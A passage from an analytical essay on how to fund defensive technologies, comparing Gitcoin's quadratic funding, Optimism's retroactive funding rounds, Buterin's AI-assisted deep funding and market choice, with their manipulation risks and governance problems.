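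The proof also assumes that donors are selfish. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) shows that the formula overspends when they are not. In the paper's example, one project benefits two people and another benefits only one. If enough bystanders give to the second project out of sympathy for its one beneficiary, it gets nearly the whole pool. Economists often leave sympathy out of the total to avoid counting the same benefit twice, and the bystanders in the example gain nothing else from the project, though one could argue that sympathy should count.

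This matters a great deal for d/acc because many people give to pandemic defence to protect others. If a thousand programmers each give $5 to protect schoolchildren, the formula counts their gifts as if all thousand needed the product themselves. The total would then measure how many donors feel strongly about the children and how easily a campaign reached those donors, but not how much the children would benefit.

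A limited pool also gives people less reason to donate, because each extra cent attracts less matching money than the theory requires. Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, proves that a variant that distributes only the pool still divides it optimally among projects if everyone has perfect information. Gitcoin's donors do not have perfect information. One organiser of funding rounds told Miller and colleagues that donors have no time to read every project's description, so their choices depend heavily on whose name they remember.

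### Fake accounts and friends

If the sponsor can afford only a tenth of what the formula prescribes, someone who poses as 20 people can still double their money, according to Buterin and colleagues. Giving $1 from each account costs $20, and a tenth of 20 squared is $40. The fraud is profitable with more than ten accounts, or more than a hundred if the pool covers only a hundredth of the formula's total. A scarce pool therefore gives some protection, but only against people unwilling to open many accounts.

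Real people can also conspire. If 100 people give $1,000 each to a sham project at the same one-tenth rate, it receives $1 million, and each of them can take home $10,000. Buterin and colleagues point out that such a group is unstable. A member who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only $199 from their share, so every member has a reason to cheat the others.

That works less well when the same people meet every few months. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, shows that teams can sustain an agreement to back each other's projects if they expect more rounds, because they can punish anyone who drops out the next time. When project teams contributed to other projects in Gitcoin's seventh and eighth rounds, both in late 2020, those projects' teams contributed back about a fifth of the time. Pasquini thinks the true share may be higher, since Gitcoin's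 records may not list every team member. Developers who use each other's software also have an honest reason to support it, and an outsider cannot easily distinguish that support from collusion, so the figure doesn't show how many of the contributions were corrupt.

Buterin and colleagues recognise that their formula is meant to help communities form, but works properly only if the members don't already have strong ties. Neighbours who agree over dinner to support a clinic are doing what one would hope citizens do, but the formula treats them like a cartel.

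### Filling and dividing the pool

Gitcoin's matching money comes from software foundations, charities and companies. In a talk before October 2022, published as Protocol Labs' *Transcription*, Buterin warned that depending on corporate donations often leads to centralized control over public goods. Quadratic funding weakens that control, because a company that pays into the pool doesn't choose which projects get the money. It can still decide how much to give and whether to give again.

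The next table shows how much of the money came from the pool in four rounds. The figures are from Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019), Gitcoin's *Funding The Future*, *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, and Gitcoin's report on round 23. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Round | Donors | Their gifts | Matching money | Average per donor | Pool's share of all the money |
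|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 477 | $163,279 | $100,000 | $342 | 38% |
| 4 | 1,115 | $143,642 | $200,000 | $129 | 58% |
| 6 | 1,526 | $227,847 | $175,000 | $149 | 43% |
| 23 | Nearly 10,000 | About $95,000 | Over $600,000 | About $10 | About 86% |

By round 23, the small donors were acting more like voters than funders. This helps participation, because many people can afford $10. It also means the round would nearly disappear if a few sponsors lost interest.

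Somebody also has to divide the matching pool into categories before anyone donates. When Gitcoin announced round 4, it promised that "we'll all decide, together" what to fund, but it had already allotted $125,000 of the matching money to infrastructure and $75,000 to media and community projects.

Pool sizes mattered a great deal in Round 8. Gitcoin set aside 100,000 DAI (a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar) for community projects and the same sum for projects connected with Filecoin, a data storage network. By Pasquini's measure, fully funding the formula would have taken about 120 times what the community pool held, but only about a fifth of what the Filecoin pool held. Community projects therefore received less than a cent for each dollar the formula would have given them. No donor could have corrected this by giving $5 to one project instead of another.

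A d/acc round would depend just as heavily on such choices. If an organiser put $900,000 in a pool for lamps and filters and $100,000 in a pool for everything else, the public could choose freely within each pool but would have almost no influence over whether lamps and filters should get most of the money, a question that Danish panels might have asked.

### Ruling on eligibility

Buterin and colleagues expected an administrator to approve projects before donors saw them, especially when a philanthropist supplied the matching money, because few philanthropists would match gifts to just any project. Gitcoin's organisers do vet projects by hand. For a technology round, somebody would have to decide whether each project was "defensive", a term that is hard to define. The list would probably leave out measures that aren't technologies, such as paid sick leave.

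Organisers also have to decide what donors may get in return. Buterin writes in his review of Gitcoin's round 4, republished on the technology site HackerNoon, that a Gitcoin employee approved one project's plan to reward its donors. The employee didn't realise that the formula over-rewards a project when people get something for themselves by giving. After the dispute, Gitcoin banned money and product rewards but tolerated informal thanks. Buterin thought the compromise was reasonable, but conceded that it made Gitcoin a "central arbiter" and somewhat less neutral.

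### Adjusting the formula

Fake accounts and collusion have forced Gitcoin to keep changing its rules. Before round 9, Gitcoin called both open research problems and brought in two outside groups to examine its data publicly. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, records that the official results of round 7 had already used a modified version of the matching formula, which gives less to pairs of donors who keep backing the same projects.

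Gitcoin later added an identity check, Gitcoin Passport. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), a management team asks users to submit social media accounts and pay some tokens, and users can raise their identity scores by locking up Gitcoin's own currency. The survey concludes that Gitcoin gave up some decentralization for the check and still faces collusion. The check also makes it harder to get gifts matched for people who lack spare money or who avoid social media to protect their privacy, including some of the people d/acc's privacy tools are for.

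The largest change, in late 2023, was a formula designed by Miller and colleagues that gives a project more matching money if its supporters come from different groups. Gitcoin knew too little about its donors to sort them by profession or location, so it grouped them by the projects they gave to. A donor to a mask project now brings in more matching money if the project's other donors usually fund games than if they usually fund masks.

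Organisers of 32 of the next 38 rounds chose the new formula or a blend of it and the original. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. All eight organisers interviewed by Miller and colleagues thought the new formula divided money better, and six had complained without prompting that the old one favoured the most popular projects. This is useful evidence, but the team interviewed only people who ran the rounds, not donors. The team also wasn't independent, since Weyl helped invent the original formula and one of its three members worked part-time for Gitcoin.

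One interviewee objected that the formula now discounts support from people who independently conclude that the same projects are good. The objection would apply to d/acc. The people who have read most about airborne disease might well all give to masks, filters and rapid tests, and the formula would discount their donations as if they came from a clique.

The team had earlier tried a stricter version with better mathematical guarantees against large groups, but its results were very even. Gitcoin's staff, round organisers and grant recipients worried because they couldn't see how the "good" projects were getting priority, so the team gave up the guarantees. The team may have been right to do so, but people who reject a formula because the wrong projects do well must already have a view about which projects should win. Here they included Gitcoin's own employees and some of the recipients.

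### Who gives

The square root reduces the advantage of wealth without removing it. In the formula, a $10,000 gift counts as much as $1 gifts from 100 different people. In round 3, four contributions made up nearly half of what donors gave. The largest, $37,500 to Lighthouse, a program for running Ethereum, counted as much as $1 gifts from about 194 people.

Later gifts were much smaller. Pasquini found that 80% of contributions in round 7 were below 10 DAI and only 3% were above 100. The average donor supported about seven projects. The formula rewards small, scattered gifts most, and they used up the pool quickly. In the main categories, the matching money due under the formula exceeded the money available within four days. After that, a project could get more only if others got less.

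It is much harder to say who the donors are. Miller and colleagues looked for public records of the groups and events that Gitcoin's donors belonged to, and found them for only about 20% of the donors. These sources don't give the donors' incomes, ages or countries. Gitcoin's organisers can't tell whether the people choosing resemble those who will use the technology, whereas the organisers of NASA's asteroid forums could at least report that too few conservatives and older people had come.

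Donors need cryptocurrency, which most people don't have, and some knowledge of the projects. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts the common criticism that quadratic funding soon becomes a popularity contest. Applicants spend a lot of effort campaigning, and donors support software they can see while neglecting the background software it depends on. For the same reason, a lamp in a station would have an advantage over an improved method for measuring ozone.

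In another review, reposted on HackerNoon as *reviewing the gitcoin grants round 5* (2020), Buterin expected the formula to do worse in fields where contributors lack expertise. He wrote that Ethereum's users know what Ethereum needs, but neither they nor average people are experts in medical support for the coronavirus pandemic.

The results of that round are more encouraging than the warning suggests. It ran in spring 2020 and included a new pool for public health. According to Gitcoin's archive, the four best-funded projects included open-source ventilators and masks, a fund for masks and test kits, and a hacker who looks for security flaws so that they can be fixed. Three years before Buterin proposed d/acc, donors were choosing technologies that he would call defensive. They could do so partly because somebody had created a health category. The grants don't show whether the ventilators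 were good.

A sponsor could remove one of these inequalities by giving each participant the same number of credits to spend instead of having them use their own money. Lechterman's proposal to give every citizen a voucher to donate works similarly. If a city used such credits to fund clean-air projects, the cleaner and the programmer would have the same amount to spend. The city would still need to tell residents apart, but unlike Gitcoin, it has a register for that.

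### The Twitter account and the negative votes

In the first days of round 4, in January 2020, a Twitter account was the leading project in the media category. Its owner, known as @antiprosynth, promoted Ethereum and argued with supporters of Bitcoin, and was asking for money to continue. At one point the account's projected match exceeded $20,000.

Many people in the community objected, and some said that tweeting takes little work and that plenty of people do it for free. In his review, Buterin considers the reply that dozens of people had backed the account with their own money, while the critics had offered only words. He thought the best answer came from financial markets, where the price of a share may reflect the hopes of a few enthusiasts rather than the average opinion if investors can't bet against it. Quadratic funding had the same problem, because donors could support a project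 but not oppose it. A Twitter account also advertises itself by doing its work, whereas programmers have to stop programming to campaign.

The other objection was that the account might do no good. Ethereum's users saw the tweets as a defence against misinformation. Buterin observed that governments also pay people to argue for them online, and probably see it the same way. Something can be good for a group and useless or harmful to everybody else. He found nothing harmful in this account's methods, but admitted he was biased. By the end of the round, other projects had caught up and the account's match had fallen to $11,316.

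Buterin proposed letting people vote against projects. *Negative votes in quadratic funding* sets out the mathematics. Each donor chooses whether the square root of their gift counts for or against the project. If 100 people give $1 in favour and 20 give $1 against, the sum of the roots is 80 instead of 100, so the total, which is the square of that sum, falls from $10,000 to $6,400. If the sum is negative, the project gets nothing.

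Opponents could already support a project's rivals, but this is inefficient. In a vote of this type with five candidates, one vote against a candidate costs one token. Giving one vote to each of the other four has the same effect on the ranking but costs four tokens. With 100 rivals, supporting them all is about a tenth as effective as voting against the project with the same money.

Gitcoin tried negative voting in round 5, in the experiment mentioned earlier that many participants hated. Few people cast a negative vote, and the effect on the results was negligible. Some opponents of the experiment gave money to everyone who had received a negative vote. *Crypto Trends 20 April 2020*, a weekly digest on a programmers' forum, noted reminders that the recipients were real people. In its archive, Gitcoin says the experiment "didn't fare well".

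In round 5, the YouTube channel of Chris Blec, another popular media figure, received $12,803, while @antiprosynth's income fell to $5,350. Donors had told Buterin that they saw the earlier sum as a reward for years of work, not as two months' salary. They felt they had rewarded that work and moved on. This makes the result of round 4 look less foolish, but it also shows that donors and critics had different ideas of what the money was for.

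Much of the opposition to negative votes may have been to their visibility. Many opponents told Buterin they would mind less if nobody could see that a vote was negative. He favoured hiding contributions anyway, through a cryptographic system called MACI that stops donors from proving to anyone how they voted. Someone who offers a bribe then can't check whether the donor voted as agreed. But donors also can't prove their generosity, and *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by @dwddao, @sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, reports that the system is still so hard to use that it suits only medium-sized groups.

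### Technologies that somebody thinks are harmful

Overpaying a Twitter account leaves less money for other projects, but funding a harmful technology can hurt people who never contributed. A formula that counts only support gives them no way to object.

Suppose 400 enthusiasts each give $1 to publish an open method for altering viruses. The full formula awards the project $160,000, even if four million people are afraid of the method. They could all give to rival projects, which would shrink this one's share of a fixed pool, but a smaller grant might be enough to finish the work. Reducing the project's share can satisfy someone who thinks it is merely a poor use of money, but someone who thinks it could start an epidemic needs a way to stop it.

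A milder example from Round 4 was Tornado Cash, a program that mixes people's payments so that outsiders can't trace them. It won about $31,200 in the technology category, and it raises the same dispute as the private payment software discussed earlier. Buterin thought it was a valuable project, but a donor who thought it would mainly help thieves had no way to register that judgement.

The formula offers some protection against the unilateralist's curse. A single optimist with $100,000 gets no match, so a dangerous project needs a fair number of supporters before it can draw on the matching pool. This is better than ten rich funders each deciding alone, but the optimist can still bypass the pool and pay for the project directly.

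Negative contributions would let objectors reduce a project's funding, but only if they had money, an account and knowledge of the vote. A large enough benefit could also outweigh the harm. If 500 people each give $1 for a project and 400 who fear for their lives each give $1 against it, the project still gets $10,000. Most legal systems would not let a majority buy the right to endanger its neighbours. Buterin and colleagues worried instead that negative contributions would turn donors into vigilantes who could defund unpopular speech.

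After round 5, Buterin still thought that some filter for bad projects was needed. His review of round 4 had suggested keeping it separate from the formula. Donors could challenge a project and holders of ether could vote on it, or an appointed board could screen projects "at first". Either arrangement would suit technology choice better than the formula alone, because judging whether a project is safe is different from choosing between safe projects. But a vote by coin holders gives the most power to the rich, and a board is the small central group that quadratic funding was supposed to make unnecessary. In a round that included biology, such a board would hold the most important power in the process, and it would need rules about who sits on it and who can appeal.

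### The claim to neutrality

Buterin defends quadratic funding in *d/acc* against people who think "public goods" is a euphemism for central planning. He agrees that central planning is dangerous, because it gives elites control they may abuse, and because plans tend to fit present circumstances and work less well as these change. His answer is "credible neutrality", which roughly means that a procedure doesn't favour particular people or projects, and that anyone can see that it doesn't. A published formula seems to meet this standard better than a committee, because it gives a dollar from a stranger the same weight as a dollar from the sponsor's friend, and anyone with the data can check the sums.

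Evidence from round 4 suggests that this makes a difference. The largest technology grants went to privacy and payment tools, while the Ethereum Foundation had a different focus and had never funded the privacy tool Tornado Cash. A project without friends on the foundation's committee can therefore seek money elsewhere. Buterin welcomed the difference in focus because it made the two sources of money complementary.

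However, the formula is neutral only between the projects on the list. In round 4, a supporter of Ethereum Classic, a rival blockchain, joined the media category and qualified for $24 from Ethereum's sponsors. Buterin compared this to the American government matching donations and finding that it had paid someone to praise Russia on Twitter. He began to consider boundaries, such as capping the match for each pair of donors according to how much ether they held. A sponsor may reasonably want its money to serve its own community, but the sponsor then decides what the money is for, and the formula is neutral only within those limits.

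d/acc needs such limits more than most programmes do. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin's complaint about markets is that they don't choose a direction for technology and that people must do so deliberately. A formula that was neutral between defence and offence would have the same fault. To make it serve d/acc, someone has to admit masks and refuse missiles, and that person chooses the direction before the first small donor arrives.

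Gitcoin's governance is a good test of whether the people who set the rules can be neutral too. It has tried to spread control by issuing a currency in 2021 that gives holders votes, and *gg20 reflections insights and future plans* reports that a Community Council was elected for round 20 in 2024. In August 2026 Gitcoin's founder posted *TEMP CHECK* on its governance forum, asking where the organisation's legitimacy comes from.

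The founder writes that a good deal of it still comes from him. He is one of the few large holders of the currency who remain active, and he can call supporters back for an important vote, though he says he does so sparingly. Gitcoin was built to avoid control by one person, but nearly seven years after round 4, he had picked the first "transitionary stewards", who are to guide it until August 2027. He writes that much of the voting power others have delegated to them "originates around me (for now)".

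He treats this as a problem to solve. Using Buterin's list of the sources of legitimacy, he wants Gitcoin to rely less on continuity and more on fairness, process and participation. He plans to supplement the stewards with a "trust graph", a public map of who trusts whom, with rules that anyone can inspect. His milestone is that "the trust graph can outvote me". This is more candid than most foundations are about their founders, and it gives outsiders a specific outcome to check. He also states that the post is a personal view and does not commit Gitcoin to anything.

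None of this shows that the founder has ever changed a grant, and the formula makes it hard to do so unnoticed. His influence lies in the decisions around the formula, such as which rounds to run, who organises them and which version to offer. Decisions like these gave Filecoin projects ample money in round 8 and community projects almost none. A trust graph might not change them much if it grows outwards from stewards he chose, and it would not include the passengers under a station's lamps. Its members could outvote him on particular questions, but most of them might still share his outlook.

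The founder also says the market Gitcoin worked in "almost completely evaporated" between 2024 and 2026. By his count, Gitcoin has distributed $69 million over almost a decade, about a seventh of what Intercept has for colds and flu alone. *Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, another post on the forum, reports that most money for Ethereum's public goods still comes from ordinary grant programmes. It says quadratic funding in 2021 was based on an assumption of abundant altruism, which has since disappeared, and it recommends methods meant to prove a project's value instead of counting its supporters.

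## Retroactive and deep funding, where juries judge value

In 2021, Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper, began paying for finished work that selected voters judged to have helped. @dwddao and colleagues trace the programme to the insight that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. Retroactive funding avoids part of Cremer and Kemp's objection that nobody can predict which technologies will be safer, because voters can judge a lamp by the infection figures two years after its release.

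Buterin contributed to retroactive funding and later proposed deep funding, which asks jurors narrower questions and uses AI models to extend their answers. Under either method, a jury decides how well each project served a purpose that somebody has to choose beforehand.

### Who votes and what they see

Optimism's voters, called badgeholders or citizens, are people with a reputation in its community. Each has one vote, regardless of how much OP, the network's currency, they own. In the first round, in late 2021, 24 badgeholders took part and 58 projects shared $1 million, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*. In the second, 69 voters gave out 10 million OP, according to Optimism's *RetroPGF2*. The third, in late 2023, had 145 voters and 30 million OP. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first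 four rounds at more than $100 million.

Cuesta Cañada (2024) reports in *RetroPGF 3* that voters in the third round faced 643 applications, in which applicants described their achievements using figures they chose themselves. Voters were supposed to follow the manual's principle of "impact = profit", meaning that a project should earn as much as the value it had created for Optimism's community. Several complained that nobody had defined impact. The form also had no question about venture capital, and some voters thought it unfair to reward well-funded companies without knowing which ones they were.

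Voters picked which applications to read. The median voter spent 16 hours on the round. *Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (Cervone, 2024) found that the average voter scored about 200 projects, which works out to roughly five minutes each.

### How ballots become payments

Suppose three voters each divide 100 tokens between an open mask design and an open lamp design. They give the mask design 100, 60 and 50 tokens, and the lamp design 0, 40 and 50.

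In Round 1, Optimism added up the square roots of the votes, which would give the masks 65% of the money. In Round 2 it used the average, which would give them 70%. In Round 3 it used the median, or middle vote, which is 60 for masks and 40 for lamps, so the masks would get 60%. If the strongest supporter of masks had given them 70 tokens instead of 100, the average would have fallen to 60% but the median would have stayed the same. A median therefore gives voters less reason to exaggerate to help a friend.

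In Round 3, the median included votes of zero but not blanks. If the mask supporter had left the lamps blank, the lamps' median would have been 45 instead of 40, and their share would have risen to 43%. Cervone calculates that a single zero cost Immunefi, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, 35,000 OP. Its 52 votes had a median of 130,000 OP, which would have been 165,000 with one fewer zero. The ballots were anonymous, so Immunefi could not ask that voter why.

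Voters can also game all these rules. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, shows how two voters can cheat the square-root rule. Each has 100 tokens and supports a different project. If each votes only for their own project, each project gets √100, or 10. If each gives half their tokens to the other's project, both projects get √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Opponents can also lower a project's median by giving it tiny amounts.

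Briman and colleagues prove that under each of the rules used in the first four rounds, voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. They recommend a more complicated rule that adds imaginary votes to the real ones before taking medians. In their simulations, it was harder to manipulate than Optimism's medians, but its other advantages were mostly small. To test accuracy, they invented a correct division of the money, generated ballots that mixed it with random preferences, and measured how close each rule's result came to the correct division. A real round has no correct division unless voters already agree on what the money is for.

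Optimism kept changing other parts of the process as well as how it counted votes. The voter numbers below come from the works already named and from two later studies by Cervone, *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)* and *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* (2024).

| Round | Voters | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Square roots of votes |
| 2 | 69 | Average vote |
| 3 | 145 | Median vote, and no payment for projects with fewer than 17 votes |
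| 4 | 108 | Votes on measures of impact instead of on projects, and a cap on each payment |
| 5 | 111 | One randomly assigned category per voter, a vote on the total budget, and expert guests |
| 6 | 138 | Guests drawn by lot from volunteers |

### Fame, lobbying and personal ties

Round 3's minimum of 17 votes led applicants to campaign. In a small poll, voters reported receiving an average of more than 15 private messages each from applicants, and one voter said the round felt "a bit like a popularity contest". In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that because Optimism uses a smaller group of experts, popularity is less of a problem than in quadratic funding, but close personal ties with the voters matter more. He also takes seriously the general complaint that funding for public goods rewards what sounds good and favours insiders who cultivate the right relationships.

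Cervone's analysis of 21,813 votes from Round 3 gives some support to the worry about fame. Projects with votes from at least 36 people tended to have higher medians than less familiar ones. This doesn't prove bias, because a project may be well known because it has done a lot of good. But Cuesta Cañada reports that some voters chose applications they already knew and liked, and skipped the rest. Being known could also hurt a project. Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 31 of them small, and had a low median, while Aestus Relay received only 22 votes and had a high one.

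Round 6 allows a cleaner comparison, because Cervone's own organisation, Open Source Observer, submitted two projects. Its reports on Optimism's data won 88,000 OP, the highest award of the round. The software that collects the data had taken far more work but won 36,000 OP. Cervone concludes that voters reward what they can see. One team's opinion of its own work is weak evidence, and his organisation provides the remedy he proposes, better measurement of impact. However, he was criticising a result that had favoured his organisation.

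Four in five voters in Round 5 gave something to every project in their category. The top project received 235,000 OP and the median project 93,000, so a team could gain by splitting its work into several applications. Upnode received 62,000 OP in Round 3 and 285,000 for three applications in Round 5, although the Round 5 pool was about a quarter of the size.

Personal ties are harder to measure. Experts in a field usually work in it, and Cuesta Cañada notes that a handful of voters used their published lists of recommendations to promote their own projects. In Round 6, voters declared 79 conflicts of interest in 4,170 votes, but such declarations will reveal ties to an employer more often than ties to a friend.

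### Guest voters and random selection

In 2024 Optimism tested whether different people would vote differently. Optimism's *Retro Funding 5* set out a plan for a random sample of about 90 citizens, who were required to vote, plus about 30 guests. Almost 100 developers applied to be guests, and Optimism used an algorithm to choose those whose record of contributions to relevant code ranked highest.

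Eighty-four citizens and 27 guests voted. Cervone classed 56 of the 111 voters as experts, including 29 of the citizens. Experts made sharper distinctions between projects. If the vote had been limited to experts, go-ethereum, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, would have received 146,000 more OP.

Optimism's *Citizenship learnings 2024* describes a test of who had voted better. Optimism showed 28 people the two allocations without saying whose was whose, and 70% thought the experts' was more accurate. But 13 of the 28 were guests themselves and probably looked for the same things as the other experts.

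Round 6, which rewarded work on Optimism's own governance, came closer to a citizens' jury. Optimism first tried to recruit guest voters at random from its social media followers, but only 2% of those it contacted agreed. It had sent private messages from its official account, and one forum member said he would have taken such a message for a scam. Optimism then asked for volunteers, got more than 200 in two days, and drew 76 by lot. Sixty of them voted, alongside 78 citizens.

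Optimism drew lots only among volunteers, which reproduces whatever bias the volunteers have, so the lottery could not produce a cross-section even of its followers, let alone of the public. About a quarter of the guests worked for organisations that had already received retroactive funding, and Optimism concluded that volunteers did not differ significantly from its citizens. Denmark's consensus conferences also relied on willing people, but the organisers then chose a varied panel from among them. Asking people for more of their time doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. According to Optimism, about half of 50 randomly chosen citizens had joined an earlier deliberation that required three live sessions, although those people already belonged to the community.

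Optimism also let its citizens decide, after the ballots were in, how much the guests' votes should count, from nothing to full weight. Citizens' House's *Retro Funding Round 6* calls this a fail-safe in case guests captured the process. The citizens chose full weight, but the guests' power still depended on the citizens, who could have discounted their votes after seeing who took part.

The guests and citizens favoured quite different projects. In another blind poll, citizens and Foundation employees thought the citizens' allocation was more accurate, while leading delegates, who vote on behalf of holders of the currency, preferred the guests'. Optimism interprets the two rounds together as evidence that people familiar with a field allocate funds more accurately. That may well be true of code, but without a separate measure of impact, the polls can only show whose judgement each group of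 respondents shares.

Even the voting software may have affected the outcome. In Round 6, its default suggestion was to give most of the money to a few projects. Only 12% of voters gave something to every project in their category, compared with 80% in Round 5. Voters had also learned from the earlier round, so the default may explain only part of the change.

### The sponsor ends the experiment

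In 2025 Optimism replaced its rounds with "missions" whose scope and budget the citizens had to approve. By the summer, citizens approved a mission by not objecting to it. The Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) told citizens to vote only if they wanted to veto a plan to spend up to 1.35 million OP. The plan passed in July with 137 individual users against it.

On 8 January 2026 the Foundation announced that retroactive funding would stop for at least a year. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) says the network needs to focus on growth and business customers, and that the Foundation may propose other uses for the roughly 775 million OP it had reserved for the programme. In June, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause for the Citizens' House, the body the badgeholders belonged to, citing low and falling participation.

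The Foundation then proposed to dissolve the council that gave out other grants. The governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, wrote in reply to Optimism's *Council Dissolution Proposal* that the Foundation "has always held the ultimate power". They abstained because a council could not work without the Foundation's money.

Over four years the programme adopted one vote per person, conflict-of-interest rules and a fairly careful method of counting votes, but none of these gave voters the power to keep it going when the Foundation decided to pause it. The Foundation had reasons for its decision, and the pause doesn't show that the voters judged badly.

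### Deep funding, step by step

Buterin designed deep funding to deal with both popularity contests and personal ties. He thinks people are bad at answering global questions, such as how much a project is worth to humanity. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 whether they were asked to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Jurors in deep funding instead answer local questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to outcome C, and by how much.

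The organisers first draw a graph that links an outcome to the projects it depends on, and those projects to their own dependencies. Suppose the outcome is a program that warns a city about viruses in its sewage, and the program relies on a DNA library, a statistics package and a map tool. A donor has $100,000 to divide among the three.

Jurors then compare a random sample of pairs. They judge that the DNA library contributed twice as much as the statistics package and six times as much as the map tool. Nobody asks them to compare the statistics package with the map tool.

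Meanwhile, anyone may enter an AI model that assigns a share to every project. The organisers look for the mixture of models that best fits the jurors' answers. This example has two models, and an equal mixture fits exactly.

| Project | Model 1 | Model 2 | Equal mixture | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA library | 50% | 70% | 60% | $60,000 |
| Statistics package | 40% | 20% | 30% | $30,000 |
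| Map tool | 10% | 10% | 10% | $10,000 |

Under Model 1, the library is only 1.25 times as valuable as the statistics package, and under Model 2 it is 3.5 times as valuable. The mixture matches the jurors' figures, with the library twice as valuable as the statistics package and six times as valuable as the map tool. It also fills in the missing comparison, making the statistics package three times as valuable as the map tool.

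Money can then move further down the graph. If half of the library's value came from the statistics package, $30,000 of the library's money would go to the package, bringing the package's total to $60,000. This is how deep funding is supposed to reach background software that donors overlook when funding depends on popularity.

With three projects, the jurors' two answers would settle the shares without any AI. The models become useful when there are too many pairs to ask about. Because jurors answer only a few questions each, Buterin expects more thought about each one and fewer opportunities for corruption. An applicant who doesn't know which juror will get which question has little reason to send 145 private messages.

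### The Ethereum trial

A trial applied the method to the software behind Ethereum. Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding* describes a single address that takes money from anyone and distributes it among open-source code repositories according to their contribution to Ethereum. About 40 jurors made 629 comparisons, about 16 each. Forty-four repositories can form 946 pairs, so the models had to estimate many of them. The organisers used the jurors' answers to judge a machine-learning contest. They took the percentages from the winning model alone, a simpler procedure than the mixture Buterin describes.

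The organisers, not the jurors, drew up the list. They took the 44 repositories from the members of three existing groups of Ethereum developers, those members' work, and candidates for membership. A forty-fifth entry is the app that Drips built to show the list.

sejalrekhan97 and devansh76 (2025), in *A Roadmap for Funding Ethereum's Open Source Infrastructure*, consider the choice of candidates the most important part by far. With a strict list, they argue, badly chosen percentages do little harm, because all the money still goes to projects that contributed something. They would draw up the list after a wide consultation, using tools such as pol.is, among Ethereum's developers, organisations and users of its forums. One reply objected that a method based on past code "is going to fund the past, not the future", and another that the graph misses testers, teachers and community organisers.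 A nurse who persuaded a town to use the sewage program would get nothing from it either.

The contest rewards models for predicting jurors' answers, so if jurors undervalue unfamiliar projects, the winning model will reproduce that mistake. Adding more jurors would not fix this. Combining answers can also hide disagreement. If half the jurors think one project is worth twice as much as another and the other half think the reverse, the best-fitting model will assign the two equal value, even though no juror rated them equally.

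### Judging contribution and choosing the goal

Suppose a donor wants to use deep funding to choose between an open vaccine platform and a phone that resists surveillance, both of which could count as d/acc projects. A juror has to say which contributed more to outcome C, and the answer depends on what C is. The vaccine platform contributes far more if C is fewer deaths in the next pandemic, but the phone contributes more if C is the freedom to organise against a government.

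The organisers could set C to something broad enough for both, such as a safer world. Jurors would then have to decide how many prevented deaths are worth a given amount of freedom from surveillance, which is the kind of global question that deep funding was meant to avoid. Their answers would reflect their own values, which the models would apply to hundreds of other projects. The vaccine's share of the money might come out as 73.4%, and a figure that precise would make a disputed moral judgement look like a measurement.

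Ethereum's trial could ignore this difficulty because people who depend on the same software mostly want it to keep working. Optimism faced some of it even within its own community. In Round 3, the top 30 recipients were almost all projects that served Ethereum as a whole, while the fifth of applications that brought Optimism the most revenue got only 5% of the rewards to applications. In an account published by Optimism, Cuesta Cañada treats this as a failure to prioritize builders who drive Optimism's adoption. The voters may have thought that Ethereum's health mattered more. More accurate counting could not have settled that disagreement, and later rounds gave voters a narrower purpose.

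A better design would separate the two decisions. Voters in Rounds 5 and 6 set the total budget and divided it between categories before anyone added up the project scores. Optimism concluded from its experiments that it should break the process into smaller decisions and use experts for some of them. A d/acc fund could ask a citizens' panel, recruited more successfully than Optimism's, to divide its money between pandemics and privacy. If the panel gave 70% to pandemics and 30% to privacy, virologists could compare vaccine projects for the first share and security engineers could compare phones for the second. @dwddao and colleagues object that expert evaluation concentrates power and lacks a democratic mandate. That objection would be much weaker if the experts were working towards a goal the public had chosen.

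This would still leave nobody with the power to refuse. A jury that thinks a project is dangerous can give it nothing, but retroactive funding cannot make its developers pay for harm. Suppose a laboratory could publish a method for altering viruses that is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or kill 10,000 people. On average, publication would cause a net loss of 4,500 lives. The laboratory would still expect to gain from publishing, because the jury would reward it if the method saved lives and could take nothing away if it killed people.

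## Markets and investors as judges of which technologies to build

Markets and courts can punish some mistakes that a retroactive jury cannot. A company that makes a mask nobody wants loses its investors' money, and customers injured by a mask may be able to sue. Defenders of markets add that customers chose to buy the mask, whereas people in a room with a donor-funded lamp did not choose the lamp.

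### The argument from consent

Someone who pays $40 for a mask has agreed to the price and can choose whether to wear it. They don't need a majority's permission, and people who dislike masks lose nothing. If a company misjudges what people need, people keep their money and the company eventually closes. Over millions of such sales, each buyer helps steer technology in a direction that no official or donor planned.

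For market demand to make the choice of a technology legitimate, buyers must know roughly what they are getting and have alternatives. The sale must also have little effect on other people, and differences in wealth must be small enough for bids to reflect needs.

Some defensive software meets these conditions fairly well. In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin described Rabby, a program for holding Ethereum's currency. It warns users before they send money to an unfamiliar address and shows them what a transaction is likely to do. He said it had caught some recent scams. Because an application's makers may profit from exploiting its users, he wants more protective software from companies that, like a defence lawyer, depend entirely on satisfying the people they serve over the long term. A citizens' panel would add little to the choice of such a program, because the person who picks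 it gets most of the protection, often finds out when it fails, and can switch to a rival.

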